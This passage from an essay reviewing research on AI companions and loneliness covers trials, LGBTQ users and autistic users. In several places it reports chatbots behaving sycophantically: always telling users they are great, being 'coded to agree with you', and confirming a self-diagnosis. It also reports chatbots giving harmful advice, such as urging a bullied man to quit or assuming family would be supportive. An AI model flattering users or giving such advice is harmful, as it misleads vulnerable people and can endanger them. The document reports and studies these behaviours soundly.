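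The plan predicted that AI conversations might either help people work through their feelings or encourage rumination, which means going over problems without resolving them. The conversations might also either make it easier to deal with other people or take the place of seeing them. The results match the pessimistic prediction in both cases. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might in some cases "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and make someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. The team could not check this because they had chosen not to see what participants wrote.

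The control group also didn't have to reflect on their lives every day. Writing about their feelings and worries in a notebook for a month might have made them lonelier too, so the design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily reflection.

An earlier experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI gives this suspicion a little support. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). A typical personal prompt was a request for the chatbot to help the user reflect on what they were most grateful for.

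For the same amount of daily use, people given personal prompts ended the month slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics (a coefficient of 0.03). That difference is tiny whether the unit is points on the four-point loneliness scale or standard deviations. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed (−0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one).

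All nine groups used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the groups, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both declines.

In their most worrying result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier (0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on it (0.10) at the end, even after adjusting for where they started. But participants chose how long to use it, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Although the finding comes from an experiment, it is therefore a correlation and has the same weakness as the surveys.

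### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual design by assigning 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All of them already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

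Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, roughly the difference between an average person and someone less lonely than 54% of people. The two-week group also saw other people in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues found no effect on general mood or the time people spent working.

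This is better evidence of displacement than any survey offers, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI. The result is also surprising, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. About 84% named productivity as their most frequent use, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected. Zhao and colleagues think that people lose contact when AI takes over small requests for help, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When they asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Another 42.3% described little or no change.

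Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have made an effort to see friends or reported what they thought the researchers expected. The one-day group, who earned much less for taking part, were also less likely to complete the final survey (74%, compared with about 86% of the two-week group). Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for this difference in dropout.

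The table sets out the six experiments. A coefficient above zero means more loneliness.

| Experiment | People | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 227 online workers | 15 minutes | Person, YouTube, sitting alone | Fell by 0.25 SD with a chatbot, 0.24 with a person |
| UBC | 296 new students | 2 weeks | Fellow student, journal | Chatbot no better than journal; fell only with fellow student |
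| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Personal topics +0.03 against free choice; voice −0.03 to −0.04 against text |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks without AI | 1 day without AI | Fell by 0.10 SD; gap of 0.16 two weeks later |

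### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because each team compared the chatbot with something different. The same chatbot could easily do better than sitting in silence, about as well as writing in a journal, and worse than talking to a new classmate. People in the French control group spent that part of the day as they normally would, which for some presumably meant being with other people, for example at dinner.

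The experiments also measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked about it within minutes of a conversation, while the other teams mostly asked after weeks. Two experiments suggest that short-term and long-term effects can differ in the same people. The UBC students felt better after talking to Sam but were no less lonely after two weeks, and the French participants enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier on average. A pleasant conversation is therefore poor evidence that a companion helps in the longer run, although users who recommend one probably rely on that experience.

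The French result can be consistent with the two experiments that found no difference, because an increase in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations would be clear in a trial of 12,000 people but would probably be missed in one of 155 or 296. I put more weight on the large trials, and both of the large trials that varied how much people used AI point towards harm.

These experiments don't establish what happens to people who choose a companion for themselves. Most of the French participants probably wouldn't have confided in a chatbot every day without being told to, and people who do so unprompted are different. CRÉDOC, a French research centre that surveys living conditions, found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or relationship purposes feel alone always or often, compared with 18% of everyone else. Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, which Hedrih describes, likewise found that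 loneliness leads people to chatbots.

The effects could be better or worse for people who choose to use a companion than for people assigned to one. Someone who opens an app at three in the morning because they can't sleep gives up very little human contact, whereas someone completing a daily task for researchers may do it when they would otherwise have called a friend. But people who choose a companion can also use it for hours a day, indefinitely, while the experiments required only a few minutes.

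Zhao and colleagues did study people who had chosen to use AI, though mainly for work and information. They accepted only people willing to give it up for two weeks if paid $40 a week. Anyone who relied on ChatGPT as their main source of company had good reason to refuse, so the experiment probably missed many of the people who would have found giving it up hardest. None of the six experiments set out to take an AI companion away from people who used it mainly for company.

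### People who were already lonely or rejected

An average can hide opposite effects in different groups. As an invented example, if a tenth of the French sample had almost nobody to talk to, and the conversations reduced their loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations but raised everyone else's by 0.1, average loneliness would still rise by 0.06 standard deviations (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3).

Fréget and colleagues planned to compare people who were more and less lonely at the start, but the abstract reports only average effects. Even that comparison would provide little evidence about excluded people. The plan counts people as lonelier if they score at least 5 on a scale from 3 to 9. Someone can score 5 by answering "some of the time" to two of the three questions and "hardly ever" to the third. About half of the pilot participants scored 5 or more, so the lonelier group would consist largely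 of people with fairly ordinary lives.

The data could support a sharper test of the effect on socially isolated people, because the first survey asked whether participants had anyone to rely on, how many dinners they ate alone and how often they met friends or relatives. If 5% said they had nobody to rely on, that would be about 620 people, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.23 standard deviations. Fréget and colleagues have promised to publish the anonymised data, so other researchers could do this analysis. They would have to interpret changes in the number of dinners eaten alone carefully, because someone who already eats alone seven nights a week cannot get worse on that measure.

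The OpenAI-linked experiment also can't show whether a chatbot affects lonely people differently, because it had no comparison group without one. Fang and colleagues found that loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end (a coefficient of 0.88), but this mainly shows that lonely people tended to stay lonely over a month, which they might have done without ChatGPT.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a trial in China with 120 severely lonely college students. According to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, students who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than students who relied on standard psychological support activities. The Replika group also became less socially anxious and more confident in dealing with other people.

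This is what social compensation predicts, and the experiment lasted much longer than any of the others. The fall in social anxiety might help someone approach other people rather than just feel better alone. But a trial with 120 people can detect only fairly large differences, and small trials that do find an effect often overestimate its size. The students also lived among thousands of potential friends, so they could use any confidence they gained right away. Someone who can't leave the house or whose neighbours want nothing to do with them couldn't use it so readily.

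Some laboratory researchers have studied exclusion more directly by making people feel rejected and then giving them a chatbot to talk to. De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment by De Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020), in which people who had just experienced social exclusion were in a better mood after talking to an empathetic chatbot than after talking to one that expressed no empathy. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the experiment shows that empathy helps, but not that talking to a chatbot is better than phoning a friend or waiting for the feeling to pass. Rejection in a laboratory is also brief and comes from strangers, whereas someone whose classmates shun them has to face the same people the next day.

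De Freitas and colleagues describe a four-week programme in which trained callers reduced people's loneliness by phoning them two to five times a week for about ten minutes. For a housebound person, calls like these may be the realistic alternative to an AI companion, but none of the trials above compared chatbots with them.

None of these trials recruited people because they were disabled, poor, LGBTQ or living somewhere remote. Guingrich and Graziano came closest, reserving a tenth of their places for people who were neither men nor women. At least a quarter of their participants were bisexual, pansexual, gay, lesbian or queer. But only about 16 people described themselves simply as non-binary, and they were randomly split between Replika and the word games, leaving far too few to estimate an effect. The Chinese trial selected people for severe loneliness, which overlaps with exclusion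 but isn't the same. These trials are therefore weak evidence on whether a companion helps or harms an excluded person over a period of months.

### Preferring AI to people

A companion might also change whom people want to talk to before it changes how often they see other people. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shift in preference in the same 981-person experiment. At the start and end of the 28 days, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

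Among people assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. The preferences of people assigned to impersonal topics hardly changed.

That last group makes this result more convincing than most of the others from the same experiment. They used the same chatbot for the same month, so the season or familiarity with ChatGPT can't easily explain why the personal group changed more. Shi and colleagues argue that the process reinforces itself, because a good experience with AI raises people's expectations of it and makes them more likely to choose it again. Chatbots are also available when friends are busy or asleep.

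They acknowledge that a stated preference may not match what people do. Such a preference also differs from emotional dependence, at least as Fang and colleagues measured it. The personal group scored slightly lower on dependence than people who chose their own topics (−0.06), even though the personal group's preferences had moved further towards AI. People in the personal group may have learned that a chatbot was better at discussing personal matters than they had expected, without coming to need it.

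Such a shift could mean that someone with a patient partner or a close friend has fewer of the conversations that keep the relationship close. But if someone's family responds to confidences with contempt, preferring AI may be sensible, given who else is available to listen. The risk for that person comes later, if they meet someone who would listen but have lost the habit of confiding in people. A 28-day experiment is too short to detect that, and a useful follow-up would record whom participants actually turned to the next time something went wrong.

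## LGBTQ people: online communities and chatbots

Many lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ) people live with a concealable stigma, a trait that others disapprove of but cannot see. They can choose whom to tell, but they may lose a friendship or a home if they tell the wrong person. They also have trouble finding others in the same position, who may be hiding too. McKenna and Green (2002), in *Virtual Group Dynamics*, argue that people with such a stigma are likely to feel alone and different, and to want very much to meet others who share it.

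The internet made it easier for LGBTQ people to find each other. In the 1990s anyone could join a newsgroup, a public discussion board on a single subject, without giving their real name. In *Coming Out in the Age of the Internet*, McKenna and Bargh (1998) concluded that taking part in a newsgroup changed people's lives offline. But the process they described depended on other members of the group, which a chatbot doesn't have.

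### Twelve newsgroups and two surveys

McKenna and Bargh, psychologists at New York University, began by watching 12 newsgroups for three weeks. Bower (1998), in *Marginal groups thrive on the Internet*, reports that four discussed mainstream interests such as politics, four concerned visible stigmas such as obesity, and four concerned things people can hide: homosexuality, illicit drug use, sexual bondage and sexual spanking. Four judges rated the messages and replies as positive or negative.

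Members of the groups about hidden traits posted far more often than anyone else. They also posted more after positive replies and less after negative ones. Replies influenced members of the other eight groups less.

McKenna and Bargh then surveyed members of some of these groups and of others like them. One survey covered 103 people who posted in the groups on homosexuality, bondage and spanking, and 49 "lurkers", who read the messages but didn't post. The other covered 59 posters and 18 lurkers from groups about government cover-ups, extraterrestrial visitors, white supremacy and citizen militias. Some people in the second survey answered only after the researchers convinced them that it was not a government plot.

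The surveys tested a chain of causes in which taking part in a group makes the hidden trait more important to how someone sees themselves. This leads them to accept the trait, and acceptance leads some of them to tell family or friends. McKenna and Green explain the wish to tell people with a theory that an important new identity feels real only once others know about it.

The answers in both surveys fitted this chain. More than 40% of respondents said the group had led them to tell family or friends about the trait for the first time. Active members also felt less isolated. Robert Kraut, whose HomeNet study had just linked internet use to loneliness, told Bower that he expected online groups to help people who have trouble finding others like themselves, including night-shift workers and physically disabled people.

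### How far the chain holds up

A survey taken at one time can't establish the order of the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking part has a correlation of 0.5 with the importance of the identity, and that importance has a correlation of 0.4 with self-acceptance. If taking part affects acceptance only through importance, the two should have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the reverse chain, in which people who accept themselves come to see the identity as more important and therefore post more, predicts the same 0.2. The reverse chain is also quite plausible, since someone who is comfortable being gay has less to fear from posting about it.

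The three weeks of observation give better evidence of the order of events, because people's later posts followed the replies they had received. But the observations show an effect of replies only on posting, not on self-acceptance or coming out.

Respondents said that the group had led them to come out, and they were well placed to know. But anyone whom a group had hurt or disappointed had probably left before the questionnaire arrived. The surveys also recorded whether people told their families, but not how the families reacted. And since the chain fitted people in white supremacist groups too, it seems to describe how a group strengthens any hidden identity, whether or not that is good for the person or others.

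*The Role of Internet Newsgroups in the Coming-Out Process*, a later case study of an Israeli newsgroup for young gay men, found that the group refuted stereotypes, helped members accept their orientation, prompted them to disclose it and led to friendships on and off the internet. An early description of a support newsgroup, collected by Elon University, quotes a young person who said the comments gave him the strength to tell his best friend he thought he was bisexual.

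These accounts describe people whom the groups helped. *The internet and sexual identity formation* warns that researchers have tended to study particular cases and the period around coming out, so they may overestimate how much sexual identity affects lesbian, gay and bisexual people's use of the internet.

### Safe and unsafe places online

Social media has largely replaced newsgroups, but many young LGBTQ people still go online for the same reason. *LGBTQ+ youth have worse mental health outcomes*, a news report, describes two surveys. In one by The Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention organisation for LGBTQ young people, 74% agreed that they go online to connect with others because it is difficult in their daily lives. In the other, by Hopelab, which studies young people's mental health, and the Born This Way Foundation, 44% felt very safe online and only 9% felt very safe in person.

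Both surveys found more depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts or attempts among young people without a safe online community. This doesn't show that the communities protect them, because a teenager without one may also have parents who check their phone or classmates who harass them on every platform, and either could explain the distress.

The same figures show that more than half did not feel very safe online. *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that queer people suffer more cyberbullying than heterosexual people, and that dating sites often exclude queer people of colour and people with HIV. Platforms can also damage a community by changing their rules, as Tumblr did in 2018 with a ban on adult content that caught many posts about gender transition. McKenna and Green had already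 noted that anonymity makes people more willing both to confide in and to attack each other.

Being ignored in online communities can also hurt. *Examining Social Media Experiences and Attitudes Toward Technology-Based Interventions* describes interviews with 20 isolated LGBTQ people aged 14 to 19 in the rural United States. They felt supported by posts from people with similar experiences, but isolated when nobody responded to their own. A chatbot always replies and rarely insults anyone, so it avoids two problems with online groups.

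### Who turns to a chatbot

In one sample of LGBTQ young people, 40% said they had used an AI chatbot for mental health support at some point, according to a November 18, 2026 brief listed in The Trevor Project's *Latest Research*. The sample came from Project SPARK, which follows 1,689 people aged 13 to 24. In The Trevor Project's *2025 U.S. National Survey* (2026), which had more than 16,000 respondents, 76% had used AI tools for any purpose.

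The 40% figure shows that many have tried it, but not how often or whether it helped. It is also unclear whether 40% is unusually high. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that almost a fifth of all Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025. But *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports the same figure of 40% among first-year psychology students, and lists surveys of adults in which it ranged from 24% to 47%. The result evidently depends heavily on how the question is worded and who is sampled.

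Studies that compare LGBTQ people with others mostly find that LGBTQ people are less enthusiastic about AI. Hopelab's *Key Findings on Social Media, Digital Tools, & Mental Health* (2024), based on more than 1,200 people aged 14 to 22, reports that LGBTQ young people were more sceptical about generative AI than their peers. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* (Shekarchi, Eleuteri and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 675 American students in which non-binary students and those who were not heterosexual were overrepresented among people who had never used generative AI. Sexual orientation did not predict using AI for mental health after the researchers adjusted for symptom severity and general AI use.

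*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 60 LGBTQ people and 13 others about 15 situations in which they might consult a chatbot on mental health, relationships, or sexual and gender health. Averaged across the situations, LGBTQ people were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used one. The 95% interval ran from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, which is wide because the comparison group was so small. Transgender people were the most doubtful, with a third feeling positive about chatbots, compared with 73% of the other LGBTQ respondents.

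LGBTQ people as a whole don't seem especially drawn to chatbots, although non-binary users of Character.AI were more likely than women to say they used it mainly for companionship. A person's access to other support better explains who uses them. Hobbs and colleagues' respondents with supportive friends or partners often saw no reason to ask a chatbot. Others said they had nobody else, couldn't afford a therapist, or lived among people who were hostile to LGBTQ topics. One would have preferred "an actual therapist in all cases" and used AI because it was free. In The Trevor Project's national survey of LGBTQ young people, 44% of those who had wanted mental health care in the past year couldn't get it.

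### A week with REALbot

Very few researchers have measured whether chatbots have any effect on LGBTQ people. The best-known attempt is REALbot, designed for LGBTQ teenagers in rural America. *The Impact of Generative Conversational Artificial Intelligence* explains that REALbot follows fixed rules rather than generating its own replies. It works through Facebook Messenger and Instagram and offers short videos, stories and advice from other rural LGBTQ young people on avoiding hostile content, limiting time online and finding real allies.

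In a study by Shekarchi and colleagues, 20 people aged 14 to 19 used the chatbot for a week. They liked it and found it easy to use. They sent an average of 49 messages each, but the median was 30, so a few heavy users sent much of the total. Their isolation, depressive symptoms and confidence in using social media did not change significantly.

This is weak evidence in either direction. With 20 people measured before and after, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.63 standard deviations of the individual changes (2.8 ÷ √20), so this one could easily have missed real effects of the small to medium size it observed. There was no comparison group, so even a clear improvement might have had another cause, and a week is a short time to become less isolated in a small town. REALbot is also designed to direct users to other people, so a good result would have been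 little evidence about companions that keep users talking to them.

Shekarchi and colleagues also describe a stronger experiment, though the device it tested isn't a chatbot. Researchers in Britain tested Purrble, a small robot meant to help people manage their emotions, with 153 LGBTQ young people who had thoughts of self-harm. Those who had it reported less anxiety and depression than the control group and found their emotions easier to manage, but there was no clear effect on self-harm. A device with no experience of being gay or transgender can apparently relieve some of the distress. The trial did not test whether it helps anyone find friends or come out.

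### Rehearsing for a conversation with a person

Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 LGBTQ and 13 heterosexual chatbot users, most of whom talked to a chatbot every day. One lesbian participant asked a chatbot to play her brother so that she could practise coming out to him. The chatbot "reacted like a brother should", and so did her brother when she told him. Afterwards, she thought she had been lucky and that it was risky to expect a real person to behave like the simulation.

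Another participant, who is transgender and gay, wanted to approach a boy but did not know whether he was gay. The chatbot told them to be themselves, and they went and talked to him. Ten of 17 LGBTQ participants used chatbots to practise social situations, and none of the heterosexual participants reported doing so. These figures probably overstate the difference, because the researchers asked only the LGBTQ group about uses connected with their identity.

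Rehearsal is the clearest way a companion might lead to more human contact, and it is useful because mistakes have no consequences. The experimental evidence is thin. Shekarchi and colleagues describe a simulator in which people practise coming-out conversations and standing up for LGBTQ people with AI characters. In an experiment with 307 people, one version of the simulator raised participants' confidence, but the researchers measured this by asking them immediately afterwards, not by observing their behaviour.

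The chatbots were weaker at giving advice. When a gay man told a chatbot that his colleagues picked on him and had stopped asking him to lunch, it told him to quit his job and try to improve himself. Ma and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes wrongly assumed that a user's surroundings were friendly, and they warn that someone who follows advice to come out to unsupportive parents could be in danger. *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens*, a review by Yesha, Orezzoli and colleagues (2026), repeats this warning.

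Most of the bad advice was just bland. A bisexual woman who asked whether her sexuality was wrong got a paragraph on why any identity is acceptable. Fifteen of the 18 LGBTQ participants were dissatisfied with how poorly the replies fitted them, compared with five of the 13 heterosexual participants.

These interviews concern chatbots from about 2023, some of which lost a user's story by the next day. Newer ones retain far more, and one respondent to Hobbs and colleagues' 2026 survey praised an assistant that retained her history. But others still called the advice generic or superficial. A chatbot can remember only what the user has told it, and a frightened teenager may not think to mention that their father has threatened to throw them out.

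### What a chatbot can replace

Of the four things an online space can offer, chatbots supply information best. Several transgender respondents told Hobbs and colleagues that AI was good at gathering scattered facts about medical transition. One man had found that websites disagreed about when to expect a particular effect of testosterone. Shekarchi and colleagues describe an Israeli study that compared eight AI models' replies to Reddit posts by queer young people with the comments people had left. The models did better on several measures, but their replies were generic and served people from conservative or non-Western backgrounds particularly badly.

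A chatbot's false claims are also harder to correct because its answers are private. On a forum, another transgender person may see a false claim and object to it, although some errors go uncorrected for years. QueerAF's *In the ‘room of one’ that AI chats create* (2026) argues that a public debate hostile to trans people can shape what a chatbot tells a user without anyone outside the conversation knowing.

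Chatbots offer acceptance readily, and LGBTQ users value it. When one of Ma and colleagues' participants came out, friends said that being gay was a mental problem, and both parents were against it. The participant went back to the chatbot to ask whether it was normal to be gay, and it said there was nothing wrong with them. Some of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents liked this readiness to agree, while others saw it as sycophancy. A person whose family calls them sick may need to be told plainly that they are not, and in this case the agreeable answer is also true. Ready agreement is less useful when someone asks whether it is a good time to come out to their parents.

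The most obvious thing a chatbot can't offer is contact with peers. One gay man in Ma and colleagues' study said that his chatbot always told him he was great and should focus on his goals. When its answers didn't satisfy him, he asked on Reddit whether anyone had been through the same thing, and people there might suggest that he sue his manager. This may or may not be good legal advice, but the people giving it have worked under managers themselves. On Reddit he could also help other people by answering their questions, which he can't do with a chatbot.

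Members of the old online groups met offline surprisingly often. McKenna and Green report that slightly more than half of nearly 600 newsgroup users had met their closest internet friend in person, and that the figure was 73% two years later. Users can't meet an AI companion in person, but it can direct them to other people or to services. Shekarchi and colleagues describe a chatbot that researchers built in Brazil to interest gay and transgender teenagers in PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV. The chatbot had the persona of a Black transgender woman. About 25% of the eligible people it reached started the medicine, compared with about 15% of those reached through other online channels. Human peer educators did better still, and more people started the medicine when human support accompanied the chatbot.

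### Can a private conversation start the chain?

The chain McKenna and Bargh describe begins with taking part in a group. Companion users often talk to their chatbot every day, but no one else in the conversation is gay or transgender or has anything to lose by being so.

At least one anecdote supports each later step in the chain. The participant whose friends called them mentally ill took comfort from the chatbot and focused on their own goals. The woman who practised on a simulated brother later told her real brother. She might have told him anyway, but the events happened in the order the chain predicts.

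The main reason for doubt is that users can learn little about other people from a chatbot's approval. In a newsgroup, a stranger could reply with contempt, and members posted less when that happened. A kind reply was therefore evidence that some people could know the secret and not mind. If a chatbot is kind to everyone, its kindness isn't evidence of this. However, it can tell a user that millions of people are gay and that many of them live happily, which may matter a great deal to someone who has heard only the opposite.

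The newsgroup observations are consistent with either view. Replies influenced people with hidden traits more than people with visible ones. Perhaps people with hidden traits had no other way to find someone like themselves, in which case a chatbot doesn't supply what they were missing. Or perhaps nobody had ever responded to that part of them, in which case almost any attentive response might help. Lurkers cared less about the group than posters did, but this doesn't settle the question. Reading without receiving replies might have little effect, or people who cared less might just not have bothered to post.

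Shekarchi and colleagues describe focus groups with 17 transgender and gender-diverse young people in Australia, for whom creating a video game character of their own gender was often a first, private step before coming out. Unlike a chatbot, the character didn't reply to them or offer information about being transgender. But many of these games have other players, who could meet the character and treat it as real.

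A companion can probably help with self-acceptance and with planning what to say, but it is probably a poor substitute for a group in giving someone a sense of belonging. A trial could test this by offering closeted volunteers either a companion or a group such as Q Chat Space, an American service where LGBTQ teenagers chat with each other under adult supervision. After a year, the researchers would ask whom each volunteer had told, how those people had reacted, and how many LGBTQ people the volunteer now knew. According to Shekarchi and colleagues, nobody has yet compared an AI service for LGBTQ young people with one run by humans.

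### When home is hostile

All of this applies only if a group is available. For someone who lives with hostile relatives, an AI companion may be the only listener they can safely tell first. One lesbian respondent in Hobbs and colleagues' survey lived in a rural, religious area and was wondering whether she was non-binary. She said she would be much more comfortable asking a chatbot than a person who might be biased. Another respondent, while still closeted, had asked AI how sexual orientation might change after transitioning. Shekarchi and colleagues describe a clinic in Nigeria where transgender men felt safer asking a chatbot about HIV prevention than the staff, because the chatbot couldn't judge them.

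The case for companions is strong for closeted teenagers, because one who says nothing to a chatbot will often say nothing to anyone. The usual objection, that companions displace human contact, therefore has little force here. Coming out sooner is not always better, since telling the wrong relative can't be undone. In Project SPARK, young people with strong family support had 45% lower odds of suicidal thoughts in the past year, so how a family responds may matter more than how soon they know. A companion that helps someone wait until they have money, a friend's spare room or a place at university has benefited them, even though McKenna and Bargh would have recorded that they had not come out.

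Confiding in a chatbot may not be safe. One of Ma and colleagues' participants trusted his chatbot partly because his mother had once gone through his belongings, and he thought that conversations on his phone or computer were more secure. They are, but his mother could still read them if she got hold of his phone. One transgender man told Hobbs and colleagues that he would not mention his gender to a chatbot because the government might be tracking transgender people, and he tried "not to leave a record". A leaked conversation could out someone to far more people than an indiscreet friend would, and the people who most need to confide in secret have the most to lose from a leak.

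Forums also leave traces, but users can often post from a throwaway account. Hobbs and colleagues point out that age checks and restrictions on social media for minors are making this anonymity harder to get. Such laws might push closeted teenagers out of online communities and towards chatbots.

Designers can reduce some of these risks. The team behind Flourish, a text-message programme for LGBTQ teenagers who had suffered online abuse and had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, took steps to avoid outing participants to their parents. Nineteen of the 20 young people they asked wanted the programme to be partly or fully automated, and most of them preferred a version that could pass them to a human when necessary. Before encouraging anyone to come out, a general-purpose companion could at least ask who else uses their phone and what would happen if a parent reacted badly.

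McBain and colleagues found that most of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody that they did so. A closeted teenager may need that secrecy at 15, but may no longer need it at 20, when they have their own room and an LGBTQ society nearby. A companion that never mentions the society would make it easier for them to stay hidden.

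## Autistic and disabled people: online communities and chatbots

Autistic people can often hide their autism too, but it takes effort. Many mask, which means they watch and suppress their own habits to pass as non-autistic. Many physically disabled people can't easily get to the places where others meet. Online communities eased both problems by letting people talk without showing their faces or leaving home. Chatbots are just as convenient, but there is no other person in the conversation. People disagree about whether chatbots make human contact easier for these users or give them a reason to do without it.

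### Time to reply and no eye contact

Robert Kraut, who had led the HomeNet studies, later studied 16 autistic adults in the Pittsburgh area with Moira Burke and Dmitri Williams. The participants logged in to their usual sites and explained how they dealt with people there. Burke (2009) explains in *Autism and social norms online* that writing suited them because nobody expects eye contact or an instant answer, and the exchanges are fairly predictable. Non-autistic people can't hear a tone of voice in an email either, so both sides have to rely on the same words. About half of the participants were actively looking for new relationships.

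Gillespie-Lynch, Kapp and colleagues (2014), in *Intersections between the Autism Spectrum and the Internet*, surveyed 291 autistic people and 311 others. The autistic group said online communication was easier to understand and control, and let them find similar people and express their true selves. Compared with the others, they enjoyed meeting new people online more and keeping up with friends and family online less. This fits social compensation, at least as an account of people's motives.

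*Computer-mediated communication in adults with high-functioning Autism Spectrum Conditions* (Van der Aa, Pollmann and colleagues, 2014) compared 113 autistic adults with 72 others, most of them Dutch. About 68% of the autistic group had met someone online whom they would not otherwise have known, against 42% of the others. They had made more acquaintances, but it isn't clear that they had made more friends. Autistic people who spent more time communicating online were also less satisfied with their lives. Time online may have made them less satisfied, but being out of work could also explain the link. 53% of the autistic group were unemployed or living on a disability allowance, against 7% of the others, and people without jobs have more time to spend online and other reasons to be dissatisfied.

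Writing also created difficulties for Burke's interviewees. They found it hard to tell whom to trust, especially when no mutual acquaintance could vouch for a stranger. They didn't know how soon to email a new friend, or how many status updates were too many. Some made contact but then struggled to keep the relationship going.

Many of them still found people like themselves. Drexel University's *Autism Online* summarises a review of studies with 3,026 autistic participants, which found that social media helped autistic people meet each other and identify more strongly as part of an autistic community.

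People with physical disabilities benefited from being online in other ways. In Second Life, a virtual world, people meet as characters they design. Each character belongs to a real person, who may also want company. A resident who can't leave the house can go to a concert with friends from three countries. They can give their character a wheelchair, mention their disability later, or never mention it. These advantages depend on how the space is designed. A deaf person can take part on equal terms in text chat but not in voice chat, and a mostly visual world may be of little use to someone who is blind.

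### Eleven autistic workers and two chatbots

Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, had 11 autistic people ask two chatbots about their own problems at work. Paprika ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, while Pepper was secretly operated by a person. Nine of the 11 preferred Paprika, and on average the group rated it more useful, more dependable and better at understanding them.

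The participants did not know at first that Pepper was human, so the preference can't simply reflect a belief that machines don't judge. Much of it came from how the advice was presented. Paprika answered quickly, in numbered steps, and sounded earnest. Pepper often asked follow-up questions before giving advice. Most participants found this off-putting, although a good adviser might well do the same.

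Five participants said they had nobody to rely on for this kind of help, and all five preferred Paprika. Others had confided in relatives and regretted it. One woman no longer asked her husband for advice about work because his reactions hurt her. One of the two people who did not prefer Paprika liked asking friends and mentors, because it showed that he respected their opinions and strengthened the friendships. This evidence from 11 people is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a chatbot's value depends on who else is available.

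Jang and colleagues also showed the answers to a counsellor who coaches autistic job-seekers. She thought the general advice was sound and often what she would have said herself, although people sometimes cite the study as showing that an expert found the advice poor. She called one answer about keeping written records "great, actually, perfect". But she objected that autistic people might struggle to apply the advice. The chatbot told one user to "be approachable" without explaining how, and non-autistic people usually take that to include eye contact. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* (2024) describes another answer, in which a user wanted friends and the chatbot told them to walk up to people and start talking.

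### Conversation on the user's own terms

Supporters of chatbots argue that they give people a conversation they can control. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about risks, acknowledges that companions might particularly help people whose disabilities keep them out of ordinary social life, and that users can rehearse difficult conversations with a companion. Critics reply that chatbots teach autistic people to mask, that practising with a machine is poor preparation for talking with people, and that the technology gives everyone else an excuse not to adapt.

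Users value the control. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr. One person, overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, typed a few words asking for help and got it. Another found it refreshing not to have to mask, because an AI doesn't take offence at a blunt reply.

Some of these conversations clearly replaced human ones. One person talked to ChatGPT about difficult emotions in order not to "overburden the people I love". Those loved ones may be grateful, but they may also never find out how badly the person is doing.

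Another weakness of acceptance from a chatbot is that chatbots tend to agree with their users. One user had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the official diagnostic criteria and became certain of being autistic after using it. The user may well be right, and many autistic adults have trouble getting clinicians to take them seriously. But another user warned that ChatGPT is "coded to agree with you", and a third had persuaded it to describe itself as "autism-adjacent". Members of an autistic forum can at least compare a newcomer's account with their own lives.

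These posts show the range of experiences but not how common each is. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, so they missed anyone who tried ChatGPT, had no strong reaction and never wrote about it.

### Masking through a chatbot

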